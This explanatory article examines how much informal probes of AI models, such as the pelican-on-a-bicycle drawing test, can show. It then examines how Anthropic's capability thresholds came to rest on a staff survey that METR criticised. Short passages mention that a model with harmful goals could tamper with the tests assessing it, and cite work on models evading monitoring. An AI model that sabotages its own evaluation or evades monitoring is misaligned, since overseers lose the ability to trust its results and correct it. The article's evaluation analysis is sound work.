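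Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* announcement advertises "website-ready, animated SVGs directly from a text prompt", and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page mentions turning still SVGs into animated ones, but neither describes how Google trained the model. Castillo writes that Google openly optimises for SVG. A Hacker News commenter recalls a Google employee whose LinkedIn profile gave this as her job, but that account is anonymous and second-hand. Willison's statement that he knows Google's staff have put effort into SVG is better evidence. Optimising for SVG would also make sense for Google, since web developers use it for icons and illustrations.

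Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to have improved at more than animated SVGs, although another Hacker News commenter thought it had made a huge leap there and little progress elsewhere. Google reported that the model more than doubled its predecessor's score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, to 77.1%, and rose from 37.5% to 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. However, it gained only two points on Epoch AI's index. The better drawings probably came from both general improvement and work on SVG, but it's impossible to tell from the published scores how much each contributed.

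### Variants that nobody has seen

Held-back variants, which are prompts similar to the famous one that the tester keeps private, can help separate possible explanations for a good drawing. A new animal on a new vehicle can expose training on the exact prompt. To detect training on animals and vehicles generally, the tester needs a different subject, such as a chessboard seen from an angle. To separate training on SVG from general improvement, the tester needs unrelated tasks that don't involve SVG.

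The comparison also needs a second model, because the variant may be harder to draw. In the July discussion, Willison said he was looking forward to a model that drew a great pelican on a bicycle and a terrible sloth on a skateboard. A commenter tried the sloth prompt on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Opus 4.7, the two models from April. Qwen's pelican and its flamingo on a unicycle had both beaten Opus's, but its sloth was barely recognisable, and the commenter thought Opus's was far better.

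The commenter concluded that the pelican was "clearly polluted", deliberately or not. Willison had named the sloth, so the commenter had not gone looking for an animal that Qwen drew badly. But this was one drawing from each model, judged by someone who already suspected training. Training on pelicans also does not easily explain the flamingo, although it may have carried over to other large birds on wheels. The flamingo could also have been luck.

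Variants less like the original prompt have had less attention. One commenter asked ChatGPT, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini for a simple cartoon knife to use as a map icon, and all three drew it badly. This is a single prompt, but it suggests that skill at elaborate animal scenes doesn't always carry over to plainer drawings. Someone else had asked for a bird on some means of transport, to see whether models would choose a pelican and a bicycle unprompted. This test doesn't require judging the quality of the drawings, but it can't separate deliberate training from accidental exposure, since a model could also make that choice because its training data happened to include discussion of Willison's test.

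Publishing a variant makes good results from later models harder to interpret, though the variant remains a fair test of models that had already finished training. When Willison published the flamingo on a unicycle, he described it as burning one of his secret tests, because any developer could then train on it and the drawings would end up on web pages that future models learn from. Castillo published all 48 of his prompts and the code, and a commenter complained that this made the prompts easier to train on.

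Tom Gally published 30 alternative prompts, such as an octopus operating a pipe organ, and tried to keep them out of training data. He tagged the pages of his site, *Pelican-bicycle alternatives* (2026), to ask AI companies' crawlers not to use them for training. Companies can ignore these requests, and the tags don't cover copies of the prompts on other sites.

A tester can easily replace one animal-vehicle pair with another, since 50 animals and 40 vehicles make 2,000 pairs. But if a developer trains on such pairs in general, a new pair doesn't help, and the tester would have to invent a different kind of task. A secret variant can also become too easy, just as private benchmarks can. And while it stays secret, nobody else can repeat the test, so readers have to trust the tester's account of the result.

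## When can an ad hoc probe be trusted as evidence?

A probe result is evidence that a model is strong only if a strong model was more likely to produce it than a weak one. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely. If the stronger of two models passes a prompt with probability pₛ and the weaker one with probability p_w, the ratio for k passes in n independent runs is

$$LR = \frac{p_s^k(1-p_s)^{n-k}}{p_w^k(1-p_w)^{n-k}}$$

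Suppose someone is using one of two models without knowing which, and the model passes a prompt five times out of five. If the stronger model passes 70% of the time and the weaker one 30%, their chances of passing all five times are 17% and 0.24%, so the result favours the stronger model by about 69 to 1. If they pass 99% and 95% of the time, the chances are 95% and 77%, and the same result favours the stronger model by only about 1.2 to 1.

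The ratio multiplies the person's starting odds. Someone who thought the two models equally likely would be nearly 99% sure of having the stronger one in the first case, but only 55% sure in the second. Someone who started at 10 to 1 against the stronger model would end up at about 7 to 1 in favour of it in the first case, and still at 8 to 1 against it in the second.

A failure on the easy prompt would be 5-to-1 evidence that the model is the weaker one, but models at this level rarely fail it, and some failures are unrelated to ability.

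Full-length tests have the same problem when models score near the maximum. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) examined pairs of models that had both scored at least 95% on a set of maths competitions and were one correct answer apart. In other saved answers by the same models to the same questions, the order reversed for 8 of the 32 pairs.

To calculate the ratio, a tester first needs to estimate the two pass rates by running the prompt on models of known strength. Strong and weak models passed the car wash question about equally often, so the ratio would be close to 1 whether the tested model passed or failed.

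### Five prompts or five runs?

The figure of 69 to 1 depends on the five passes being independent evidence. Passes on five different prompts are roughly independent, but passes on five runs of one prompt are not, because any quirk of that prompt affects every run.

In the extreme case, each model would always pass or always fail any given prompt, with the stronger model passing 70% of prompts and the weaker one 30%. The first pass would then favour the stronger model by 2.3 to 1, and running the same prompt four more times would add no evidence. Passing five different prompts would favour the stronger model by 69 to 1.

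Real models can be close to this extreme. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 recent programming problems five times each, under two sets of instructions. On average, a model passed all five times or failed all five times on 80% of the problems. If pass rates varied as much across a tester's prompts as across these problems, and followed a beta distribution (a common assumption for rates), five passes on one prompt would favour the stronger model by only about 3 to 1. One pass on each of two different prompts would be better evidence, at 5.4 to 1.

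Zhou and colleagues calculated that even unlimited reruns would narrow the margin of error on a score by 14% for the median model and at most 23% for any model. They recommend two or three runs, mainly to find out how much chance affects the score, and using the rest of the budget for new problems. Their models ran at a setting that made answers fairly predictable, so reruns may help more at the settings people normally use.

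The choice of questions matters less when two models answer the same ones, because a hard question lowers both scores and most of its effect cancels out. Luck between runs does not cancel out, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds that it usually matters more than the choice of questions in such comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, the gap between two models that each get about half right must be 11 percentage points to be statistically significant if the calculation ignores that they answered the same questions. Comparing them question by question and averaging many runs reduces this to between two and four points.

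Both models should get the same prompts. But when there are only a handful, adding new prompts is still more useful than rerunning the same ones many times, because using the same prompts doesn't cancel out each model's own quirks.

The prompts also need to be really different. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small maths model on school problems generated from templates. When each of 100 problems came from its own template, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from one random selection to another. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points. The textbook approximation is that m problems from the same source are worth

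$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

separate ones, where ρ (here not a rank correlation) is the share of the variation in results that the source explains. For the maths templates ρ was about 0.74, so five variants of one template are worth only 1.3 separate problems. For coding tasks from the same software project it was typically 0.034, and five tasks are worth 4.4. Five animals on five vehicles probably fall somewhere in between.

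Rewording a question is more informative than repeating it. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, asked four models the same questions in seven equivalent wordings, five times each. In 11 of 12 comparisons, answers differed in correctness more often across wordings than across repeats of the same wording. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, for example, a small Qwen model's answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% when it changed.

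### Passes and failures

Likelihood ratios can also help determine whether a model can do a particular task at all. Suppose a model that can do it passes 80% of the time, and one that can't passes 0.1% of the time by luck. A single pass then favours "can" by 800 to 1, while a single failure favours "can't" by only about 5 to 1, because a capable model still fails 20% of the time.

| Task | After a pass | After a failure |
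|---|---|---|
| Unseen and hard to guess | 800 to 1 for "can" | 5 to 1 for "can't" |
| Same, but the judge accepts 5% of bad answers | 16 to 1 for "can" | 5 to 1 for "can't" |
| Guessing works half the time | 1.6 to 1 for "can" | 2.5 to 1 for "can't" |

A pass is therefore strong evidence only if the task is new to the model, hard to guess and carefully judged. Wang's example is a model that solves an important open problem, which nobody would dismiss as a sample of one. But people learn almost nothing from a failure on the same problem, since they expect it.

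A failure can have many causes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists an unstable answer, ambiguous wording and mistakes in extracting the answer, and calls a single failure "an observation rather than a diagnosis". The model may also have refused the request, or its effort setting may have been too low, or so high that it ran out of tokens. Repeating the prompt doesn't help if every run has the same problem. If one failure favours the conclusion that the model can't do the task by 5 to 1, five independent failures favour it by about 3,000 to 1, but five failures that all come from switching reasoning off still favour it by only 5 to 1. A tester who wants to show that a model can't do a task should change the wording and the settings between attempts.

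Published research often leaves out these details. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, collected 18,574 records of papers that evaluated language models. They estimate that about half of the abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Only 21% of the full-text articles on reasoning models specified whether reasoning was on or off. The median paper had tested a model that scored about 10 points lower on Epoch AI's index than the best one available at the time. For the same screenshot, "GPT-5.5 failed on 3 May with reasoning off" is a much more useful report than "AI can't do this".

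A pass is also limited evidence, because it doesn't show that a model can do the task reliably. Faghih and colleagues looked at pairs of models with nearly the same average success across wordings. In about half of the pairs, one model was more likely to succeed on at least one of five wordings, while the other was more likely to succeed on all five. People who post the best of several attempts may therefore prefer a different model from people who need a right answer every time.

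Passing or failing an ad hoc probe doesn't by itself show how strong a model is overall. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's perfect score on the car wash question was almost no evidence that it was stronger than GPT-5.2.

### Checks, in order

These checks start with the cheapest ones, so that a tester can reject a bad prompt before spending much on it.

1. Try the prompt on the models to be compared, and drop it if nearly all of them pass or nearly all of them fail. It has little information to give about those models.
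2. Run it two or three times on each model, with the same tools and comparable effort settings. Write down the model version, the date and the settings.
3. Write several variants and keep some of them private. For a trick question, include a version in which the obvious answer is right.
4. Decide what counts as a pass before seeing any answers. Then have someone else, or a short program, remove the models' names and shuffle the answers before judging.
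5. Compare the resulting order with other measures of strength, using only current models.
6. Set a date to repeat the checks, such as the next round of major releases.

Variants of a probe can differ in ways that spoil the comparison. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires different wordings of a prompt to keep the task, content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring the same. If one version asks for a single word and another for an essay, the result may change because of the format rather than the question. Testing a new animal on a new vehicle deliberately changes the content, but the other requirements still apply.

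The tester should also choose the list of prompts beforehand and report all the results. Suppose two equally good models each try 20 prompts once, and pass each with a probability of one half. There is a 99.7% chance that the first model passes at least one prompt that the second fails, and the same chance of the reverse. Someone who wanted a screenshot that made either model look better could almost certainly find one.

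### How much agreement to expect

The fifth check is the hardest to pass, but including old models can make it look much easier than it is. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) found this effect of restricted range in a study of more than 50 benchmarks, *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* They recommend using at least ten models and reporting agreement for both wide and narrow groups.

Even good benchmarks disagree about models that are close together. In November 2026, Lin and Lin took pairs of recent models that were within three places of each other in the upper half of a ranking. For each of nine benchmarks, they used the other eight to predict which model would do better on it. Their predictions were correct about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

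If a benchmark agrees with other benchmarks 71% of the time on which of two closely matched models is stronger, its result favours the model it ranks higher by odds of 0.71/0.29, or about 2.4 to 1. A favourite prompt is unlikely to do better than a whole benchmark. Requiring a probe to agree with other measures 90% of the time among current models would rule out most benchmarks too.

Dropping every prompt that disagrees with an index would also be a mistake, because the remaining prompts could then only reproduce the index's results. A prompt that disagrees with the index may still be a good test of what the tester needs the model to do.

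### Six prompts and three models

In this invented example, a tester compares models A, B and C, which rank in that order on other measures. The table shows how many times out of five each model passed, first on the original prompt and then on a private variant.

| Prompt | Original (A, B, C) | Variant (A, B, C) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the letters in a famous word | 5, 5, 5 | Not run | Drop: too easy |
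| Answer a trick question about an errand | 0, 5, 0 | 5, 0, 5 | Drop: B's answer never changes |
| Draw a famous animal | 3, 2, 5 | 3, 2, 0 | Drop: C does well only on the original |
| Write a funny toast | 5, 3, 1 | 4, 3, 1 | Drop: the differences vanish in blind judging |
| Plan a trip from a timetable | 4, 3, 1 | 4, 2, 1 | Keep |
| Find the bug in a short program | 4, 2, 1 | 5, 3, 1 | Keep |

The letter-counting prompt fails the first check. Fifteen passes in a row don't prove that the models always pass, since an average pass rate of 80% could occasionally produce the same streak, but there is little reason to keep testing the prompt.

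The errand question separates the models perfectly, but B answers it correctly only because it has a fixed tendency to recommend driving. B still recommends driving in the variant, where walking is the right answer. A tester who used only the original question would conclude that B had the best common sense.

C's drawings go from five passes to none when the animal changes. A and B do as well as before, so the variant isn't simply harder. C's developer may have trained it on the famous prompt, though we can't tell from the scores whether this was deliberate.

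The toast prompt seems to agree with the other measures, probably because the tester knew which model had written each toast and was influenced by the models' reputations. With the names removed, each model passes three times out of five on the original prompt.

Across the two remaining prompts and their variants, A passes 17 of 20 runs, B passes 10 and C passes 4. If all 20 runs were independent, a gap as large as the one between A and B would occur about 4% of the time between equally good models. That is fairly good evidence that A is better than B at these two tasks. It is weaker evidence about general strength, because there are only two tasks. Even if each task were as informative as one of Lin and Lin's benchmarks and the two were independent, their agreement would favour A by only about 6 to 1.

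Three models are also too few for the fifth check, because a prompt that ranked them at random would match the other measures one time in six. With ten current models, the tester could compare 45 pairs, which would be a much better test of whether these prompts track strength.

### Matching the questions to the model

A tester can waste fewer runs by giving each model questions near its own level. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this, called Fluid Benchmarking, based on computerised exams that give each student harder or easier questions depending on the answers so far.

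The method first estimates the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks and their discrimination (how well they separate stronger models from weaker ones), using published results from 102 models. Every new model starts with the same question. After each answer, the method updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the unused question that is most informative at that level. A right answer usually leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one. The final result is the ability estimate, because the percentage of correct answers would be misleading when models answer different questions.

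Hofmann and colleagues tested Fluid Benchmarking on saved copies of six models from various points in their training. They compared it with asking randomly chosen questions, scored either by the percentage correct or using item response theory. One of their measures was how far apart a model's ranks were on two benchmarks of the same ability. The table gives the average difference in rank, so lower is better.

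| Method | 10 questions | 50 questions | 100 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, percentage correct | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Random questions, item response theory | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

Fifty well-chosen questions did slightly better than 500 random ones scored in the usual way. With ten questions, more than half of the improvement came from better scoring and the rest from choosing questions to suit the model. With 500 questions, choosing them this way cut the fluctuation in scores between checkpoints by more than half, while better scoring alone did not reduce it.

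Fluid Benchmarking also avoided faulty questions, because these tend to be poor at separating strong models from weak ones. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in the sets that Fluid Benchmarking chose.

The ability estimate was also slower to reach a ceiling than the percentage score. During the last 30% of one model's training, its percentage score on the HellaSwag benchmark no longer clearly improved, while the ability estimate kept rising. A version of the test that stopped as soon as the estimate was precise enough needed about 20 questions early in another model's training and more than 80 midway through.

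These results cover an unusually wide range of ability, since a model early in its training can do very little. They don't show that the method could separate this month's leading models, which are much closer in ability. The method also depends on past results from models of similar strength. If none of the 102 models could answer a set of questions, the method treats those questions as equally hard and can't measure how far a much stronger model has moved beyond them. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the difficulty estimates regularly.

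### What a private user can borrow

Someone with a dozen or more prompts can use the same idea without software. They sort the prompts by how many earlier models passed them, start near the middle, and move to a harder prompt after a pass and an easier one after a failure. Most runs will then use prompts that the model might either pass or fail. A lucky early pass can lead to prompts that are too hard, so it is worth going back to an easier one before stopping.

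*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) describes a more formal version for an AI agent that its developers keep changing. The method estimates each question's difficulty from the agent's own earlier runs, then repeatedly picks the question the agent has closest to a 50% chance of passing. A private user who kept old results could use them to estimate difficulty too. The paper's test stops after a fixed number of questions, but a test can also stop when the margin of error is small enough, as *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes.

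Most of the work is in finding out how hard the prompts are. Running 20 prompts three times on each of ten models takes 600 runs, which would cost $48 at 8 cents each, roughly what Castillo paid per drawing. Judging 600 drawings at 20 seconds each would take more than three hours. The difficulty estimates would still be rough, because a prompt that five of the ten models pass could easily be one that most such models fail or one that most of them pass.

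Public data can save some of this work. The archive that accompanies *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* holds more than 10.7 million answers that 444 models gave to over 160,000 questions, so a user can look up how often earlier models passed a question. But newer models may have seen these public questions in training, so the archive is most useful for learning what makes a question hard before writing a private one.

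Adaptive tests also have practical drawbacks. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, notes that choosing questions one at a time makes a test take longer, and that models are harder to compare because they end up answering different questions. Comparison is a bigger problem for a private user than for a large laboratory, because a private user has rougher estimates of difficulty, and one model may score higher only because it got easier prompts. To compare two models of similar strength directly, it is usually better to give both the same few prompts, chosen near their shared level.

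### Does this just turn the probe into a benchmark?

A tester who follows all six checks has built a small benchmark. With private variants, fixed scoring and blind judging, a set of prompts is hardly an informal probe anymore.

An ad hoc probe can still test things that public benchmarks don't, because the tester chooses the tasks and what counts as a good answer. In the experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, the preferred model changed with the imagined user even when the programming problems stayed the same. In their guide for practitioners, they suggest describing the intended users, adapting an existing set of tasks to them and judging the answers by what those users care about. In their survey, 83% of respondents were interested in tools that would make this kind of testing more structured or automatic. Most of them already tested models informally and evidently didn't think more structure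 would defeat the purpose.

How much care a probe needs also depends on the claim. Someone who wants to know whether a model can draw a map icon for a website can ask for one and see whether it works. Blind judging and comparison with an index would add nothing. Someone who uses that icon to argue that one model is stronger than another needs all six checks, and should expect a modest likelihood ratio even then.

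Testing by careful rules loses some of the value of casual testing, because people who play with a model notice things they hadn't planned to measure, such as the sudden change in the style of GLM's pelicans. These observations are weak evidence, but they can suggest what to test properly. Castillo's experiment with 1,008 drawings, for example, started with a suspicion people had formed by looking at pelicans.

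## How much do safety decisions rest on informal evidence when formal tests run out?

Someone who misjudges a new model by its drawing of a pelican loses very little, but AI companies base some of their safety precautions on how capable they judge their models to be. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties precautions to levels of ability. In early 2026, one of these levels, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic worries that AI with this sort of ability could speed up AI progress so much that the company's methods for assessing and reducing risk would no longer work.

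For this kind of decision, Anthropic has to know whether a model is above or below a particular capability level, which a correct ranking of models doesn't show on its own. It therefore needs tests that are still informative near that level.

### The tests Claude Opus 4.6 outgrew

AI companies publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) includes several tests of the model's ability to do AI research. For each test, Anthropic had chosen a score above which it could no longer easily rule out that the model had reached AI R&D-4.

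| Task | Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level computer code | 190 times faster (427 with experimental tools) | 100 times |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 34 times faster | 4 times |
| Carry out small AI research projects | Score of 0.612 | 0.6 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 66% of the complex checks passed | 90% |

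The model missed the compiler threshold but passed most of the others, and Anthropic concluded that these tests were no longer useful for ruling out AI R&D-4. A low score used to be strong evidence that a model was below that level, because a model that can't do small research projects could hardly replace a researcher. But a researcher's job involves far more than short tasks with a clear measure of success, so a high score is much weaker evidence that a model has reached the level. Once models started passing, the tests could no longer show whether a model had reached AI R&D-4.

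Opus 4.6 also saturated all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability. The company wrote that it could no longer use them to track progress.

Anthropic also disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software that tested it and to analyse the results. A model with harmful goals could have interfered with its own assessment. Anthropic found no evidence of such goals and didn't consider the risk significant in this case.

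### The survey of 16 employees

With most of the automated tests saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the tools around it. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of AI, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so Anthropic included a wider range of staff this time.

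Eleven people answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that Opus 4.6 could already replace such a researcher. Several of the last five had given other answers inconsistent with this view, with some, for example, doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then gave the result as none out of 16.

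Anthropic used this result to conclude that Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, though it called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model". An internal team critiqued the findings before the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made the final decision.

The most detailed outside criticism came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the survey's lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought there was a 40% chance of reaching the level within three months would therefore have produced the same result as 16 who thought it was impossible, even though a 40% chance would be alarming. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

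METR also objected to the follow-up conversations. Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk, so any changes of mind could only lower the number of such answers. Anthropic had a good reason to check inconsistent answers, but some of the other 11 people may have misunderstood the question too. METR considered this a minor issue and had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, although METR had seen only summaries of the conversations.

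One of the five never gave a new answer. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. In its original review, METR (2026) called this a miscount. The accurate result was 15 people who put the chance below 50% and one who had not directly answered.

The wording may have encouraged low estimates as well. The table containing the main question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubted that employees could accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, because of its earlier experiments on AI and programmers' productivity. The survey gives some support to this doubt, since participants' estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Differences between jobs must explain some of that range, but probably not all of it.

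The respondents worked for the company whose product they were judging, so they may have had a stake in the answer. They also knew the job better than any outsider, and a survey can cover parts of the job that short tests miss. Staff mentioned that the model lacked "taste" and struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new. Anthropic argued that measuring effects on its real research could be more accurate than any fixed set of tasks. That is a reasonable argument for surveying staff, but not for surveying so few of them or using such a coarse scale.

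Anthropic's response was limited. METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer in a revised report and removed that criticism from its updated review, but kept its criticisms of the answer scale and the wording.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a series of newsletter posts on the model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model under its existing safeguards. But he thought the formal tests no longer revealed much and that everyone was "relying on vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions". In the second post, he predicted that Anthropic's process would not reliably reach the right answer for Opus 5.

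### What depended on the answer

The survey had little effect on the precautions required for Opus 4.6, which would have been much the same if all 16 people had answered yes. AI R&D-4 required a security standard that Anthropic already met and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic had already promised to write such a case for every leading model stronger than Opus 4.5, so that it wouldn't have to depend on subjective judgments of ability. It published the case for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, within days of the release.

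If a test can no longer show whether a model has passed a capability threshold, it is sensible for a company to take the precautions meant for models that have. This gets harder at higher levels, where the precautions cost more and some don't exist yet. Anthropic had not worked out detailed commitments for the next level, AI R&D-5, at which AI would dramatically speed up AI progress.

The survey mattered more in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low". METR agreed with the rating but thought the published evidence was inadequate to support it. One objection was that AI could make progress dangerously fast without replacing researchers entirely, for example if it ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

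METR agreed with the rating mainly because of evidence from elsewhere. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of research. Those months of use are informal evidence too, but fairly good evidence, since many people would have noticed such a breakthrough and had no reason to hide it.

But this evidence arrives only after release, so a company can't use it to decide whether to release a model. It also doesn't exist for models that stay inside the company. In December 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* that Anthropic had published data on three internal models from August, September and November. None of them had been released, and the November model was well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model.

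METR had less of a stake than Anthropic's staff, but it was not fully independent, because Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review and veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR wants future agreements to drop the veto.

### Expert judgment with a scale that still works

Expert judgment can be more rigorous than the survey. To assess the risk from biological weapons, Anthropic asked people with PhD-level expertise to write a laboratory protocol with a model's help. Deloitte, a consulting firm, designed the trial and the marking scheme, which counted up to 18 critical failures. Anthropic would have been concerned by an average below 1.8. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, so the test still had plenty of room to measure improvement before reaching that threshold.

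It was less useful for comparing models. The group that had used the older Opus 4.5 averaged only 5.6 failures, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, but it had four days to do the work instead of three. The difference therefore may not mean that Opus 4.6 is less helpful. As with reasoning effort in the car wash question, a change in conditions can look like a change in ability. The difference didn't affect the decision, because both averages were far above 1.8.

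### When the time horizon ran out

METR's best-known measurement, the 50% time horizon, also reached its limit in 2026. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits the same kind of curve as in item response theory to the model's results, with human working time in place of difficulty.

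METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. METR called measurements in this range "unstable and less meaningful" and doesn't give precise estimates above 16 hours.

Suppose a model tries each of the five longest tasks once and passes them all. Its true pass rate on tasks of that length could still be as low as 48%, so its time horizon could be about 16 hours or many times longer.

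The problem had been growing for some time. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR thought the upper end was so high because its test suite had too few long tasks, not because Opus 4.5 could be that capable.

Better statistics can't make up for missing tasks. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) judged that more complex statistical models were fairly unlikely to move its estimates outside their existing margins of error. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to make because an expert needs at least two working days to complete a single 16-hour task, and METR needs many of them.

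METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. That limit matters because Anthropic's staff had named managing week-long tasks, or about 40 hours of work, as one of the main things Opus 4.6 couldn't do. METR's tasks could not reliably separate a model that manages two days of work from one that manages a week. By late 2026, METR's front page also listed an article whose title described the abilities that matter for AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

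### Watching the slope

Anthropic's main alternative is its own modified version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this version applies item response theory to Anthropic's internal benchmarks as well as public ones. The index has no maximum because Anthropic can add harder benchmarks as the old ones saturate.

A high score doesn't show whether a model could replace a researcher, so Anthropic also looks at how fast its models' scores are rising. If AI were greatly speeding up AI research, those scores should rise faster than before.

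Anthropic's best models up to Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year, an estimate based on eight models. *Overview: Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that the rate rose with Mythos Preview to between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic placed the change in slope. Applied to 13.6 points a year, that would mean 25 to 58 points a year. Anthropic attributed the increase to advances made by its human researchers and concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

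The wide range is a serious weakness, since a modest acceleration and a dramatic one could require very different precautions. Too few models came after the bend to show which had occurred. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released later that April, was only about a point above the old line, so the faster pace did not hold for every new model.

Lewis's complaint about the distances on such scales also matters much more here than for ranking models, because a slope is a distance divided by time. If the scale stretches the top end, progress will appear to speed up even if it hasn't.

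Even a perfectly measured slope wouldn't show what caused it, so Anthropic had to judge whether people or AI were responsible, and it had an obvious interest in the answer. Its judgment may well have been right, but outsiders can't repeat the calculation because some of the benchmarks are internal.

When models score near the top of existing tests, harder tests can also restore some of the ability to tell them apart. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026* describes a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an unreleased model scored 62.8%, so stronger models could still score noticeably higher. It is still hard to decide which score would mean that a model could really do a researcher's job.

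### Could training loss replace the tests?

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better, and measuring it doesn't require test questions. Companies would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

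Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lorica observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that loss has also held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

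But Kaplan saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most important is that loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
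| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has by far the best loss but only the third-best score. The rank correlation between loss and score is about 0.2, though Anthropic chose these examples to show where loss fails. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

A limit would have two other drawbacks. Companies could change the loss figure by adjusting how they train a model or format the text used to measure it. They might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare trends between companies but not the figures themselves.

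Anthropic would be subject to any limit the industry adopted, so Kaplan has a stake in the argument. The figures still support his main criticism, and many of them come from a competitor's models. He proposed combining measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

The last of these is the closest to what Anthropic wanted to learn from its survey, and it is still very hard to measure. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to study it in October 2026. METR could share its overall conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers move faster. That is a plausible safety concern as well as a commercial one, but the redactions mean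 that readers have to trust METR's judgment.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This would reduce the problem of a company judging itself, but it wouldn't necessarily make the evidence clearer. METR had seen what Anthropic redacted and found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.
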